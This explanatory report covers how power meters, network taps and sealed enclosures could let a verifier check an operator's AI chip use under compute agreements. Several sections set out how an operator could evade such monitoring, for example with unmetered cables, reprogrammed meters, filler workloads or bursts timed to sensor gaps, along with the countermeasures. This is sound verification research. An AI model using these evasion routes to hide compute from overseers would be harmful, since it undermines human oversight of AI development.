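# Power meters and interconnect monitors for verifying how AI chips are used

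## Why put meters on AI chips?

An outside party could use power meters and interconnect monitors to check how a data centre's AI chips have been used. A power meter records the electricity the chips draw, and an interconnect monitor records the data that passes between them. Interest in these devices comes from work on AI regulation and arms control. A state may be unwilling to limit its own AI development if it cannot check that its rivals observe the same limit. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) starts from this problem. National regulators face a milder version of it with the companies they oversee.

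### Chips, operations and energy

An accelerator is a chip designed for the arithmetic of AI rather than for general computing. The best-known examples are data-centre graphics processing units (GPUs) such as NVIDIA's A100 and H100. A server holds several accelerators along with ordinary processors, memory and network cards, and servers are mounted in cabinets called racks. The interconnect is the set of links that carry data between accelerators, servers and racks. These links differ greatly in speed, and engineers treat a group of accelerators joined by very fast links as a single unit called a pod. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) distinguishes data-centre accelerators from gaming GPUs by their faster interconnect.

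AI work on this hardware is mostly either training or inference. Training produces a model by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, over thousands or millions of small steps. Hundreds or thousands of accelerators may work on this together for weeks or months. Inference means using the finished model, for instance to answer a question. It needs far less communication between chips, which is why, as Shavit notes, someone who has copied a trained model can run it on consumer hardware.

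The usual measure of computation is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: one addition or multiplication on numbers with a fractional part, stored in a standard format. The format matters a good deal. An A100 can do at most 19.5 trillion operations a second on 32-bit numbers with its general-purpose cores, but 312 trillion on 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion on 8-bit integers, according to figures that Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, take from NVIDIA. (Operations on integers are strictly not FLOPs, though rules on computation often count them too.)

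A compute threshold is a number of operations above which a training run triggers a duty such as registration, reporting or an audit. US Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set one at 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, and developers had to report models that passed it until President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that the largest systems of 2024 had used about a tenth of that. Running continuously at their 16-bit peak, 10,000 A100s would need a little over a year to perform 10^26 operations. Real training commonly reaches about half the theoretical peak, so two years is more realistic. Such thresholds therefore apply to training runs that use thousands of chips for many months, and most verification proposals are not designed to detect much smaller runs.

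Power is the rate at which a device uses energy. It is measured in watts, and one watt is one joule per second, so a chip that draws 500 watts for an hour uses 1.8 million joules. Kimpson and colleagues regard power as the physical signal most directly linked to computation because every operation uses some energy, so the total energy a machine has used limits how many operations it can have done. But total energy is only a rough guide to the amount of computation, because the energy per operation changes with the number format, the voltage and even the values that the chip multiplies. The chip's owner can choose all of these, so the same amount of energy could have powered very different numbers of operations.

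### The operator and the verifier

The party that runs the chips is the operator, and the party that checks on it is the verifier. (Most of the literature calls the operator the "prover", a term from computer security.) The operator might be a company under a national regulator, or a state under an international agreement. A state would also have to control the companies on its territory. Shavit describes the operator as a "covert adversary", one that may gain from breaking a rule but will break it only if it can still appear to comply. On this assumption, the verifier needs a high enough chance of detecting violations, but does not have to make them impossible. It must also expect the operator to tamper with any instrument it can reach unnoticed.

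In the framework of Baker and colleagues, verification starts with organisations declaring which large groups of AI chips they own and what they use them for, down to the model weights, the training and usage data and the code. The weights, data and code are among an AI company's most valuable secrets, and the verifier must not see them. One solution is a small, separate computer cluster that the operator and the verifier both guard. The operator loads its files there, the verifier's tests run on them, and both sides make sure that only a very short result, such as pass or fail, comes out.

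Such tests show that the declared work is genuine and follows the rules, but not that the declaration is complete. Suppose an operator declares that 10,000 chips spent three months answering users' questions, when a fifth of them were training an undeclared model. Every item in the declaration may be true and pass every test, because the violation is in what the operator left out. To find it, the verifier has to compare the declared work with all the work that the chips did or could have done. This is called compute accounting, and meters are meant for it. Baker and colleagues chose to account for chips because electricity has too many other uses, and data and algorithms take up too little physical space to track.

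A meter on known chips cannot reveal a second data centre that the operator has hidden, so the verifier needs other methods to find one. It also cannot show what a model is for. As Shavit points out, training a model for a harmful purpose needs the same hardware as training one for a good purpose, and the two differ at most in code and data.

### Three sources of evidence

AI chips already contain performance counters, which programmers use to find out why their software runs slowly. These counters tally arithmetic operations, memory accesses and data sent over the interconnect, so they come closest to measuring the quantity that a compute threshold limits. But *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains that the user can control and reset them. A verifier who relies on a counter must trust the chip, its firmware (the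 low-level software that controls it), its driver and every step by which the reading leaves the machine. Attestation could help. The device would sign a statement that it produced a certain reading at a certain time, and the verifier could check the signature. However, a valid signature doesn't show that the reading was correct when the device signed it, and Kimpson and colleagues write that the tamper-resistant read paths and attested monitoring firmware needed for trustworthy readings do not yet exist.

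An off-chip meter is physically separate from the accelerator. It may measure the electricity supplied to the machines or, as Kimpson and colleagues describe, pick up their electromagnetic emissions, sound or heat from close by. Its readings reach the verifier without passing through any of the operator's chips or software. But the verifier must trust that nobody has tampered with the meter and that all the electricity goes through it, so Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors may have to look for hidden cables and unmetered backup generators. The verifier also needs a sound way to convert joules into operations, which is the hard part of using an off-chip meter and is unnecessary with a counter.

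A network tap copies or fingerprints the data that crosses a link, so it gives the verifier much more information than a bandwidth monitor, which records only how much data crossed and when. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a design with taps on every wire that carries information between a cluster and the outside world. The taps compute hashes, short fingerprints that tie the operator to the data without disclosing it. An auditor can later pick a hash and demand the data behind it, which goes to a facility that checks it in confidence. The purpose is to stop the results of undeclared work from leaving the building through the tapped wires, whatever the chips inside have been computing. Passive splitters divert light from the optical fibres to the taps, and the design needs no processor that both sides trust.

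The verifier must still be sure that every wire has a tap. Baker and colleagues add that for taps between the chips themselves, the traffic must be unencrypted or the operator must share the key. They also say that full coverage would require redesigning or modifying links that are proprietary or packaged with the accelerator. Taps further from the chips are easier to install, but less of the traffic passes through them.

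### Why separate devices?

Baker and colleagues group these sources into six layers. Each layer is a set of similar methods that could, if fully built, verify an agreement on its own, so an operator who defeats one layer still has to get past the rest. Three of the layers are security features inside the chip, network taps, and analogue sensors such as power meters. The other three, which depend on people, are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and the work of national intelligence agencies. The sensor layer also needs trusted computers to rerun random parts of the declared work, because a power reading cannot confirm that the work took place.

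The case for devices separate from the chip rests largely on incentives and cost. When the same chip runs the work and produces the evidence about it, making the evidence more secure may mean a slower chip or a later release, which manufacturers have commercial reasons to avoid. The verifier may also have no reason to trust the chip's supplier, as would be likely between the United States and China. Flaws in finished hardware usually can't be repaired, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. A separate device doesn't slow the chip down, and it can be simple, with an open design that both sides inspect. Technicians can also add it to chips already in use.

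The cost argument seems to deserve more confidence than the security argument. To show the industry's poor security record, Baker and colleagues cite a graduate student who broke Intel's Trusted Platform Module with a laptop in 2020, but they concede in a note that the same case counts against dedicated security devices. They also expect on-chip features to eventually have the smallest margins of error, because off-chip devices must infer from outside what a chip has done. Keeping those errors small might require one sensor per accelerator, or millions in total. One per rack would be far cheaper but less precise. Nobody has yet built or tried to break many of the designs being compared.

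### How the proposal developed

The idea of comparing declared with available computation is older than the idea of metering it. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) observed that an auditor might uncover unreported work by noticing that an organisation had more computing power than it reported using on a project. Their main worry was that AI developers had no standard way of counting operations, particularly when a project mixed number formats. They recommended that one or more laboratories account for a single project in great detail, which would have relied on the laboratories' own figures.

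Three years later, Shavit assumed opponents as capable as government hacking groups and proposed collecting evidence inside the chip. Firmware would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and check the snapshots against the operator's training records. Governments would track the supply of chips so that nobody could amass a hidden stock. Shavit acknowledged that many of the hundreds of thousands of AI chips already on the market lacked the necessary security features and might be impossible to retrofit.

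Wasil and colleagues survey ten verification methods, one of which is monitoring the electricity that reaches a whole facility. A state would obtain grid data by espionage, or measure activity on the grid with its own devices, and convert the energy into a rough number of operations. Wasil and colleagues thought this might catch only large violations, and noted that it could be evaded by putting the data centre inside a power plant.

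The "secure meters" of O'Gara and colleagues are instead on-chip counters that the user cannot reset except under agreed conditions, such as the renewal of a licence. They would count arithmetic operations, memory transfers and the data leaving the chip. A regulator could use the count of data leaving the chip to check that a cluster keeps to an agreed bandwidth limit. These counters require new chips. In the same year, Baker and colleagues added a detailed plan for metering from outside the chips but close to the hardware, at the level of a server or even a single accelerator, without replacing the chips.

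The idea has since entered at least one draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) provides for continuous on-site verification of chip use and lists measurements of power, heat and networking among the methods. If the available methods cannot give enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off. It was still unclear then how much assurance a meter could give. Kimpson and colleagues note that earlier research had mostly predicted the power draw of known workloads under cooperative conditions. A verifier has to infer the workload from the meter reading while the operator tries to mislead it.

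A verifier might hope to learn three things from power meters and interconnect monitors. The first is how much computation ran, which is the quantity a compute threshold limits and the one most directly related to total energy use. The second is what kind of computation ran, since an agreement might restrict training but not inference. The pattern of power and traffic over time matters more here than the total, though Baker and colleagues consider such classification too coarse to enforce rules on specific types of development. The third is which chips worked together. Thousands of accelerators training one model must exchange data heavily, whereas the same accelerators could serve users in small groups with far less traffic between them. A power meter on each chip would not record which chips were communicating with each other.

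## Where can a chip's power be measured, and how accurately?

A verifier could put a meter at almost any of the devices that electricity passes through between the grid and an AI chip. One meter at the grid connection covers thousands of chips, but its reading also includes the power used by the cooling, the network and everything else in the building. A meter beside each chip excludes nearly all of that, but a large data centre would need thousands of them.

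*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes how power travels from the grid to the chips in a 150-megawatt Meta data centre with about 83,000 of NVIDIA's GB200 accelerators. Each of its five buildings has twelve main switchboards. These receive power from the grid and pass it through smaller switchboards to power panels, which supply the racks. A main switchboard carries up to about 3 megawatts and a panel up to 197.5 kilowatts. Inside a rack, power supply units convert the alternating current to direct current, and voltage regulators on the circuit boards then lower the voltage to the roughly 1 volt the chips use.

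### Meters for the building

Baker and colleagues expect that a few standard electricity meters could measure a whole data centre. This is the simplest retrofit, because nobody has to open a server. It is harder to work out how much of the reading belongs to the accelerators. For planning purposes, Meta allots 300 kilowatts of each main switchboard's 3 megawatts to mechanical systems, mostly cooling. Cooling demand rises in summer and can briefly exceed the planned level. The network that joins the accelerators takes another 8 to 9% of the data centre's 150 megawatts, and Meta budgets about a tenth of server power for supporting machines such as storage. The verifier has to estimate and subtract each of these loads, and every estimate adds some error.

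A data centre with 10,000 accelerators draws 13 megawatts if each accelerator accounts for 1.3 kilowatts, including its share of the servers, network and cooling. (Meta's planning figures for the older H100 come to about 1.4 kilowatts.) A meter that reads 1% low would miss 130 kilowatts, the draw of 100 accelerators. Utilities generally bill large customers with more accurate meters, commonly of accuracy class 0.5 or 0.2. The class number is the percentage error permitted under test conditions, so in this data centre the permitted errors would equal the draw of 50 and 20 accelerators.

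These numbers are small compared with the thousands of chips in the training runs that compute thresholds target. The subtraction is the less reliable step. If cooling uses 10% of the 13 megawatts, a verifier who misjudges it by 10% will be off by 130 kilowatts, as much as with the poor meter. Measuring for longer doesn't necessarily reduce the error. Kimpson and colleagues assume that a meter's random noise averages out over time, but a meter with a 1% calibration error will still be wrong by 1% after a year.

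Sampling speed is less of a problem. Meta's control software already records the load on each power device once a second, which is more than enough for measuring energy use.

### A server at the rack

Racks contain power distribution units, which are essentially industrial power strips, and many of these can report how much electricity passes through them. *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (Latif, Newkirk and colleagues, 2024) used one at Brookhaven National Laboratory to measure, once a minute, the power drawn by a server with eight H100s. The readings covered the server's CPUs, memory and fans as well as the H100s, but not the rack's water-cooled door, which ran off a separate distribution unit.

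| Workload | Median power (kW) | Average GPU utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | 1.86 | – |
| Image classifier, small batches | 4.68 | 36% |
| Image classifier, large batches | 6.26 | 77% |
| Language model with 13 billion parameters | 7.92 | 93% |
| GPU stress test | 7.97 | 100% |
| GPU and CPU stress test | 8.43 | 100% |

The server drew at most 8.42 kilowatts while training the language model and 8.48 in the combined stress test, though its manufacturer rates it at 10.2. A verifier who expected a busy server to draw its rated power would therefore overestimate its peak draw by about 1.7 kilowatts. That is more than one and a half times the power drawn by each accelerator and its share of the rest of the server.

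The stress tests also show a limit of measuring from outside the server. Loading the CPUs added almost half a kilowatt when the accelerators were already fully busy, and someone reading only the meter could not tell this from extra work on the accelerators. The two image-classifier runs went through the same images the same number of times, but one used 123 kilowatt-hours and the other 30. They differed only in batch size, the number of images the model processes between adjustments to its weights. An honest operator's choice of batch size can therefore change the energy used for the same training by a factor of about four.

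The server drew power through six standard outlets, so a verifier could probably place a meter between the outlets and the server. Baker and colleagues suggest using meters at this level to count the hours in which chips were active, which is a fairly coarse quantity. The lightest training run in the table drew nearly 3 kilowatts more than the idle server, so an ordinary meter should be able to distinguish the two.

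### Power supplies and supply lines

The power supply units in Meta's racks already contain a metering circuit, so measuring power there needs no new hardware, but the operator controls the equipment. The circuit reports a value every 100 milliseconds, software averages these values over a second, and the monitoring system logs a result every few seconds. Ardestani and colleagues compared the readings with those from an oscilloscope on a rack's input and from sensors in the power panels, and found that the power supplies consistently read too high. They suspect that the causes are differences in averaging and a deliberately cautious design, since readings that are too low could lead to an overload. Using the 70th percentile of each minute's readings instead of the maximum brought the totals close to those of the panel sensors. A verifier with access only to the power supplies could not have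 found or corrected the error.

Much of a rack's power goes to equipment other than the accelerators. In Meta's plan for a rack of 36 accelerators, each limited to 960 watts, the accelerators and their memory use 34.6 of about 56 kilowatts. The switches that connect them use 9.4 kilowatts, the CPUs and their memory use 3.6, and the power supplies lose about 2.2 as heat. A meter on the direct-current side of the power supplies would measure everything except those losses.

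To measure the accelerators alone, the verifier needs a sensor on each one's supply line. Baker and colleagues describe an interposer, an insert that sits between the chip and its power supply. They expect that precise measurement at this point may require changes to the server's design.

Laboratories have measured power on the supply lines of single desktop machines. Researchers at ESAIL, an energy-efficiency laboratory in Heidelberg, route a computer's supply cables through a measuring board that takes more than 400 readings a second, with a nominal accuracy of about 3%. A graphics card also draws power through the slot that holds it, so they added an adapter there. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, took 5,000 readings a second with a comparable device. It has a resistor of known, very low resistance in the supply line, and the current is calculated from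 the small voltage across it. Their setup missed up to 10 watts that can reach the card through a low-voltage line in the slot. Clamp meters, which sense the magnetic field around a cable, work without interrupting the line, but Yang and colleagues describe them as less accurate.

A supply-line meter and a built-in sensor can give considerably different readings. ESAIL found that the built-in sensor of an AMD consumer card read about 20 watts lower than the laboratory's external measuring board. The gap in total energy was 11.7% when the card trained one image model and 15.9% when it trained another that used memory more heavily. The laboratory attributes the gap to losses in the card's voltage regulators and to other parts outside the chip. Capacitors on the card also smoothed the external reading, so it missed short bursts that the built-in sensor recorded. NVIDIA's documentation says its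 built-in reading covers the entire board, so NVIDIA cards may not show the same gap.

### The accelerator's own sensor

The built-in sensor costs nothing extra, and users can read it with nvidia-smi, a program that comes with NVIDIA's driver. Yang and colleagues tested this reading on more than 70 GPUs by running a program that switches the chip between high and low power at chosen intervals. On the A100, the reading updates every 100 milliseconds but averages power over only 25 of them, so it misses what the chip draws in the other 75. The H100's "instant" reading has the same gap, while its default reading is an average over the past second.

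The unrecorded periods hardly matter for a steady load. But when Yang and colleagues ran a load on an A100 that repeated every 100 milliseconds, the errors in measured energy had a standard deviation of up to 30%. Adding short pauses to shift the load relative to the measuring window brought this below 5%. An operator could try to hide heavy bursts by placing them in the unrecorded periods. According to Yang and colleagues, users cannot set or synchronise the start of the window, which would make this harder, but an operator who can work out the timing from the readings may still be able to do it.

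NVIDIA says its power sensor is accurate to within 5 watts. Yang and colleagues compared the sensor with their external meter and found an error that grows with the load, usually within 5% in either direction. At the H100's limit of 700 watts, 5% would be 35 watts. The likely cause is the sensor's measuring resistor, whose exact resistance varies from card to card. On any single card, the relation between the two readings is almost perfectly linear, so a verifier could correct the steady-load error by calibrating that card once against a trusted meter. Across thousands of cards the errors might partly cancel, but this is not guaranteed. The resistors can also be tampered with, as overclocking enthusiasts do when they short-circuit them to let a card draw more than its power limit.

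The A100 also keeps a running total of the energy it has used, and Kimpson and colleagues relied on this counter for their experiments. NVIDIA publishes no accuracy figure for the counter on that chip, so the researchers assumed ±5%, which NVIDIA documents only for the power readings of two much older generations. In their measurements of overhead power (the power not used for computation), this assumption accounts for 7.9 of the 41.2 watts of uncertainty, and the rest is real variation between idle states. A meter on the power feed would have its own calibration error instead of the counter's unknown error. It would also measure cooling and conversion losses that the counter omits, so Kimpson and colleagues expect it to increase the uncertainty about overhead.

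Slow or averaged readings are a common problem in research on GPU energy use. According to *PowerSensor3* (2025), which presents an open-source external meter, researchers have had to lengthen their test programs by several orders of magnitude to collect enough samples. This problem doesn't affect a verifier who wants only monthly totals, but it does affect one who wants to see how power draw rises and falls as the chip works. Operators also now have their own reasons to smooth out those changes.

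### Why operators smooth their power draw

In a large training job, all the accelerators compute at the same time, each on its own portion of the data, and then exchange results before starting the next round. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, explains that a chip can draw close to its design limit while it computes and close to its idle power while it communicates. *EasyRider* (2026) reports that an H100's power drops by about 80% between these phases, in milliseconds. When tens of thousands of chips do this together, the building's demand can jump by tens or hundreds of megawatts.

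The frequency of these swings worries grid engineers as much as their size. In a power trace that Choukse and colleagues took from H100 racks during training, most of the fluctuation was between 0.2 and 3 cycles a second. Long transmission lines and turbine generator shafts have natural frequencies close to this range, and a load that pulses at such a frequency can cause growing oscillations and damage equipment. In January 2019, the output of a faulty generating unit in Florida swung by about 200 megawatts, causing grid oscillations that stopped only when the unit was disconnected. A large training job could produce bigger swings, so utilities may limit how fast a data centre's demand can change and how much it can fluctuate.

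Operators can keep within such limits by giving the chips dummy work whenever their power would otherwise drop. Choukse and colleagues built a program called Firefly that monitors each GPU's activity and fills the gaps with matrix multiplications, slowing the real job by less than 5%. Meta's version runs continuously, because its power monitoring was too slow to switch the filler on and off in time. It can draw nearly 800 watts per GB200 and yields the chip when the real job needs it. Ardestani and colleagues report that it completely removed the training pulses from a large cluster's power draw and affected performance by less than 3%. SemiAnalysis, an industry newsletter, estimates that a gigawatt-scale site would spend tens of millions of dollars a year on the wasted energy.

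The GB200's firmware can produce a similar effect without a separate program. The operator sets how quickly power may rise and fall, a minimum power level, and how long the chip holds that minimum after its work stops. The minimum can be set as high as 90% of the chip's design power. Choukse and colleagues simulated that setting on their training trace and found that it increased energy use by 10.5%.

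Storing energy near the chips avoids most of this waste. Capacitors take up about half the volume of the power supply for NVIDIA's GB300 racks and hold 65 joules per accelerator. They charge when the chips draw little power and discharge when demand is high. NVIDIA claims that this reduces peak demand on the grid by up to 30%. eeNews Europe links that figure to a test in which the rack trained a language model. NVIDIA has announced the same feature for GB200 racks, though a Georgia Tech engineer told Utility Dive that it is limited to the company's high-end systems. Energy can also be stored further upstream. SemiAnalysis reports that xAI chose Tesla's Megapack batteries for its Colossus site in Memphis. Choukse and colleagues recommend combining storage in the rack with controls on the chip, because enough storage to cover the start and end of a training job would cost too much.

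### What smoothing removes from a reading

Energy storage between a meter and the chips changes the timing of the readings but not the total energy measured, apart from charging losses. NVIDIA's charts for the GB300 power supply show that the current entering the unit is much smoother than before, while the current leaving it for the chips has the same spikes. A meter at the rack's distribution unit would therefore miss much of the rapid variation, and a meter between the power supply and the chips would record it. Even that second meter would miss the finest detail, because capacitors in the server absorb changes that last microseconds to milliseconds, as *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026) explains.

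An upstream meter can miss more of the chips' activity when more energy is stored between it and the chips. The capacitors' 65 joules can supply 1 kilowatt for only 65 milliseconds, so the meter would still show that a chip was busy for an hour. Batteries for a whole site can supply power for much longer, and a meter on the grid side of them would partly record when they charged. To find out when the chips drew power, the verifier would need a second meter between the batteries and the chips.

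Moving the meter closer does not help against dummy work or a firmware floor, since both change what the chip itself draws and add energy that the declared job did not need. Meta's filler, for example, sends real instructions to the chip's matrix-multiplication units, so part of the power goes to useless arithmetic. Choukse and colleagues considered using a lower-priority but useful job as filler, but preferred artificial work because a useful job would have to save and restore its state at every interruption, which would slow both the smoothing and the main job. An operator with something to hide might accept that slowdown. The verifier would see a flat, high power draw in either case, and could not tell from the meter whether the gaps between training steps contained throwaway arithmetic or an undeclared job.

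## How can the verifier trust the readings?

Calculations of how much computation a power reading can rule out are valid only if the reading is genuine. Kimpson and colleagues assume it is. An operator with something to hide might alter the meter, change its data on the way to the verifier, or power the chips through an unmetered cable. Cryptography can protect the data once the meter has recorded it, but guarding against the other two risks requires physical measures.

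### From the cable to the verifier

Suppose a meter on the supply to a server with eight accelerators measures 2 kilowatt-hours between 14:00 and 14:15, an average of 8 kilowatts. A sensor in the meter turns the current in the cable into a small voltage, and a converter measures this voltage thousands of times a second and turns it into numbers. A processor then signs the result, but nothing protects the data before that. If someone tampers with the wire between the sensor and the converter so that the voltage halves, every later step will still work as designed, and the verifier will receive a valid signature on a reading of 1 kilowatt-hour. The sensor, converter and processor therefore belong in the same sealed box.

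The processor multiplies the current by the supply voltage, adds up the energy and writes a record with the total, the start and end times, the meter's identity and a serial number. Firmware controls these steps, so it needs protection too. With secure boot, the processor checks a signature on the firmware before running it, and rollback protection stops it from accepting an older version with known flaws. Petrie and Aarne (2025) warn in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that physical interference during the check can make a processor accept firmware that it should reject. Repeating the check is a common defence. Secure boot shows that the meter started with approved code, as long as the hardware worked properly.

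Next, the processor computes a hash of the record and signs it with a private key stored in the device. The verifier checks the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if even one digit of the record has changed since signing. A valid signature proves that a holder of the key signed this exact record. To conclude that a particular meter signed it, the verifier must also be confident that nobody has copied the key. The verifier also needs a register of each meter's key and cable, because if the operator moves a meter to a less busy cable, it will still sign valid records.

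An operator could try to resend validly signed records from a quiet Sunday on a busy Monday. The timestamp helps only if the meter's clock is right. For stronger evidence, the verifier can send the meter a random number, called a challenge or nonce, to include in its next signed record. Nobody could have predicted the number, so the meter must have signed the record after the verifier sent the challenge. If the challenge goes out at 14:15 and the record arrives at 14:16, the signature is at most a minute old. The measurement inside it could still be older if the firmware is faulty or malicious. Each record can also include the hash of the previous one, so that the verifier can detect missing or out-of-order records.

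The records can travel over the operator's network, since any change would invalidate the signature, but the operator can withhold them. A meter that stops reporting may have broken down, or someone may be opening it. Petrie and Aarne suggest that protected devices send a frequent "all OK" signal, and that someone investigate any device that fails to send it on time. The verifier checks each record's signature, key, challenge and serial number, then compares the reading with those of other meters.

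### Electricity that bypasses the meter

These checks cover only the current that passes through the meter. If the operator runs a second power cable to the server that bypasses the meter, the meter will still sign accurate records for the first cable, but those records will omit the power drawn through the second.

Comparing meters at different levels of the power system can reveal some of these diversions. The electricity entering a power panel must equal the electricity leaving it, apart from small losses, so the panel's meter should match the sum of the meters on the racks it supplies. If someone runs a cable from the panel around a rack's meter, the panel's meter will read higher than that sum.

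The comparison can reveal smaller diversions when it is made close to the chips. One of Meta's panels could supply three 56-kilowatt racks, or 168 kilowatts in total. If every meter may be wrong by up to 0.5%, the panel and rack readings could differ by about 1.7 kilowatts without any tampering. A 5-kilowatt diversion, enough for about four accelerators, would be too large for meter error to explain. At a 3-megawatt main switchboard, the permitted errors could add up to 30 kilowatts, enough to hide the same diversion.

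Comparing meters will not reveal a cable from a source that none of them covers, such as a generator or a second grid connection, so the verifier has to search the building for such cables. Baker and colleagues refer to design information verification, in which inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check nuclear facilities against their declared designs, including during construction, to make sure that there are no hidden rooms or pipes. Inspectors could check a data centre's cable routes in the same way. Seals on ducts and cabinets, together with cameras, could then show whether anyone had changed the wiring between visits.

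Inspectors could also test the wiring by disconnecting the backup batteries and switching off the metered supply. Any machine that stays on must have another source of power. The test interrupts the operator's work, so it would probably have to wait for scheduled maintenance. Measuring heat would cause less disruption. Nearly all the electricity a server uses turns into heat, whichever cable it came through, so inspectors could estimate power use from the flow and temperature rise of the cooling water. A flow of one litre per second that warms by 10°C carries away about 42 kilowatts. Heat measurements are likely to be less accurate than an electricity meter, but they could reveal a large hidden supply unless the operator had also hidden some of the cooling.

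### Enclosures and seals

No one can guarantee that a real enclosure is tamper-proof, meaning that it keeps every intruder out. A tamper-evident enclosure only has to ensure that interference leaves a trace an inspector can find. Petrie and Aarne consider this sufficient for verifying how chips have been used, as long as tampering with a large number of devices could not go undetected. It can't guarantee how chips will be used, because an operator that has decided to break an agreement openly won't be deterred by what an inspector finds afterwards. To guarantee future use, Petrie and Aarne propose tamper-responsive enclosures, which detect an intrusion as it happens and permanently disable the accelerator.

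One way to detect an intrusion is to surround the electronics with a fine conductive mesh and monitor its resistance or capacitance, which changes when someone cuts or drills through it. A battery keeps the monitoring going when the mains power is off. Another approach, called a physically unclonable function, derives the signing key from the mesh's electrical properties, which differ slightly between enclosures. Damage to the mesh changes those properties, so the device can no longer reproduce its key. This approach needs no battery, but deriving the key may take seconds, whereas active monitoring can respond in milliseconds.

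It is hard to say how well the best enclosures would withstand a serious attack. Petrie and Aarne found four products on the market, from IBM and Private Machines, with the highest rating under FIPS 140, a US government standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody has publicly broken any of them, although an older IBM device was broken. A hardware-security expert told Baker and colleagues that researchers had broken the guarantees of every dedicated security module they had obtained. Both accounts can be true only if independent researchers have not had a proper chance to attack the four products. Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat the best current enclosures, at a cost per device that is difficult to estimate.

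That cost matters because the operator would have to repeat the attack on many devices. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that the right standard for tamper resistance depends on the opponent. For companies and well-funded private groups, tampering only needs to cost more than compliance. A state with a specialised laboratory could open and alter individual chips, but doing this to thousands would be implausibly expensive. Against a state, the verifier would mainly need the attack to leave evidence. Ansari is more worried about a state planting a flaw during design or manufacture, because the flaw would be in every device.

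A meter is easier to enclose than an accelerator, partly because its electronics produce little heat. NVIDIA's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, so an enclosure around it must let air or coolant through. Accelerators also fail, and the more of them an enclosure contains, the sooner someone will have to open it for repairs. However, a meter's enclosure must cover the point where the sensor meets the cable as well as the electronics.

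Petrie and Aarne's own proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), combines a secure enclosure with a "guarantee processor" that checks how an accelerator is being used. A prototype already takes high-resolution power measurements from outside the accelerator. Power measurements are useful here because they are hard to falsify without physical modifications and can be used to check other measurements. But a working power sensor is little evidence that its enclosure would survive an attack. One of the intrusion detectors that Petrie and Aarne describe monitors changes in how radio waves travel inside the enclosure, and its developers had so far tested it only with metal probes.

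Nuclear inspectors have relied on tamper evidence for decades. The IAEA leaves cameras and radiation detectors running in nuclear facilities between visits, in housings designed to show interference. It photographs the pattern of scratches inside each of its traditional metal seals before use, then checks the seal against the photograph when it comes back. Electronic seals send light through a loop of optical fibre and record when anyone opens the loop. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that some Cold War seals could apparently be beaten, but doubt that anyone could defeat seals across a large share of a data centre unnoticed, especially if inspectors combined several kinds of seal with cameras. But Baker and colleagues point out that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies instead of discovering them itself.

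### Calibration checks

An intact seal doesn't show that the meter inside reads correctly. In 2010 the FBI sent an alert, later published by the journalist Brian Krebs, about electricity theft in Puerto Rico. The FBI believed that employees of the utility and former employees of the meter manufacturer were reprogramming smart meters for cash. They did not have to open or damage the meters, which then typically recorded half to three-quarters less electricity than they should have. The utility read its meters remotely and saw nothing unusual, but a spot check found that about 10% had been altered.

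An inspector can catch this kind of tampering by putting a trusted reference meter on the same cable and comparing the two meters' readings over a range of loads. The inspector should do this without notice and during normal work, since malicious firmware could otherwise detect the test and report correct readings until it ended. The inspector can also compare the firmware with the approved version. Meters need regular calibration even if everyone is honest, because sensors drift with age and temperature.

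### How many meters must inspectors check?

A large data centre with a meter for every accelerator would have tens of thousands of meters, but inspectors can check a random sample. Suppose that a share *p* of the meters has been altered and the inspectors choose *n* of them. Each choice has a probability of 1 − *p* of being an unaltered meter, so the probability that all *n* are unaltered is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The probability of finding at least one altered meter is therefore:

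1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If 1% of the meters are altered and inspectors check 300 at random, they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one altered meter, because the chance of missing them all is 0.99^300, or about 0.05. A sample of 300 works about as well for a million meters as for 10,000, and slightly better for a small data centre, since inspectors would not check the same meter twice.

The formula assumes that inspectors always recognise an altered meter. If they recognise only half of those they check, they need about twice as many inspections:

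| Share of meters altered | Inspections for a 95% chance, perfect recognition | Inspections for a 95% chance, half recognised |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 10% | 29 | 59 |
| 20% | 14 | 29 |

A verifier needs few inspections to catch a large violation. An operator would have to falsify 2,000 meters to hide all the power drawn by a fifth of 10,000 chips, and 14 good inspections would probably find at least one of them. The operator could instead make every meter read 20% low, but the first calibration check would expose the fraud. Only an error small enough to pass as normal inaccuracy would go unnoticed.

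Sampling is less suitable for the few large meters further up the power system. Meta's data centre has 60 main switchboards, which supply an average of about 1,400 accelerators each. If the operator altered one switchboard's meter, a random sample of ten would miss it five times out of six, so inspectors should check all 60.

The operator must not learn which meters are in the sample early enough to repair or replace them, but inspectors can still spread their visits out. If 1% of the meters have been altered, checking 75 randomly chosen meters every quarter gives a 53% chance of finding at least one altered meter each time and a 95% chance over the year, provided the altered meters stay in place. Checking more meters would not reveal a flaw in the approved design, because the inspectors' reference copy would have the same flaw.

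### Protecting the operator from the meter

An operator also has reasons to distrust the meters. The verifier may represent a rival state, and it wants to install thousands of sealed meters next to the operator's most valuable machines. A meter could contain a hidden transmitter, record details of the chips' work that the agreement doesn't cover, or damage the machines on command.

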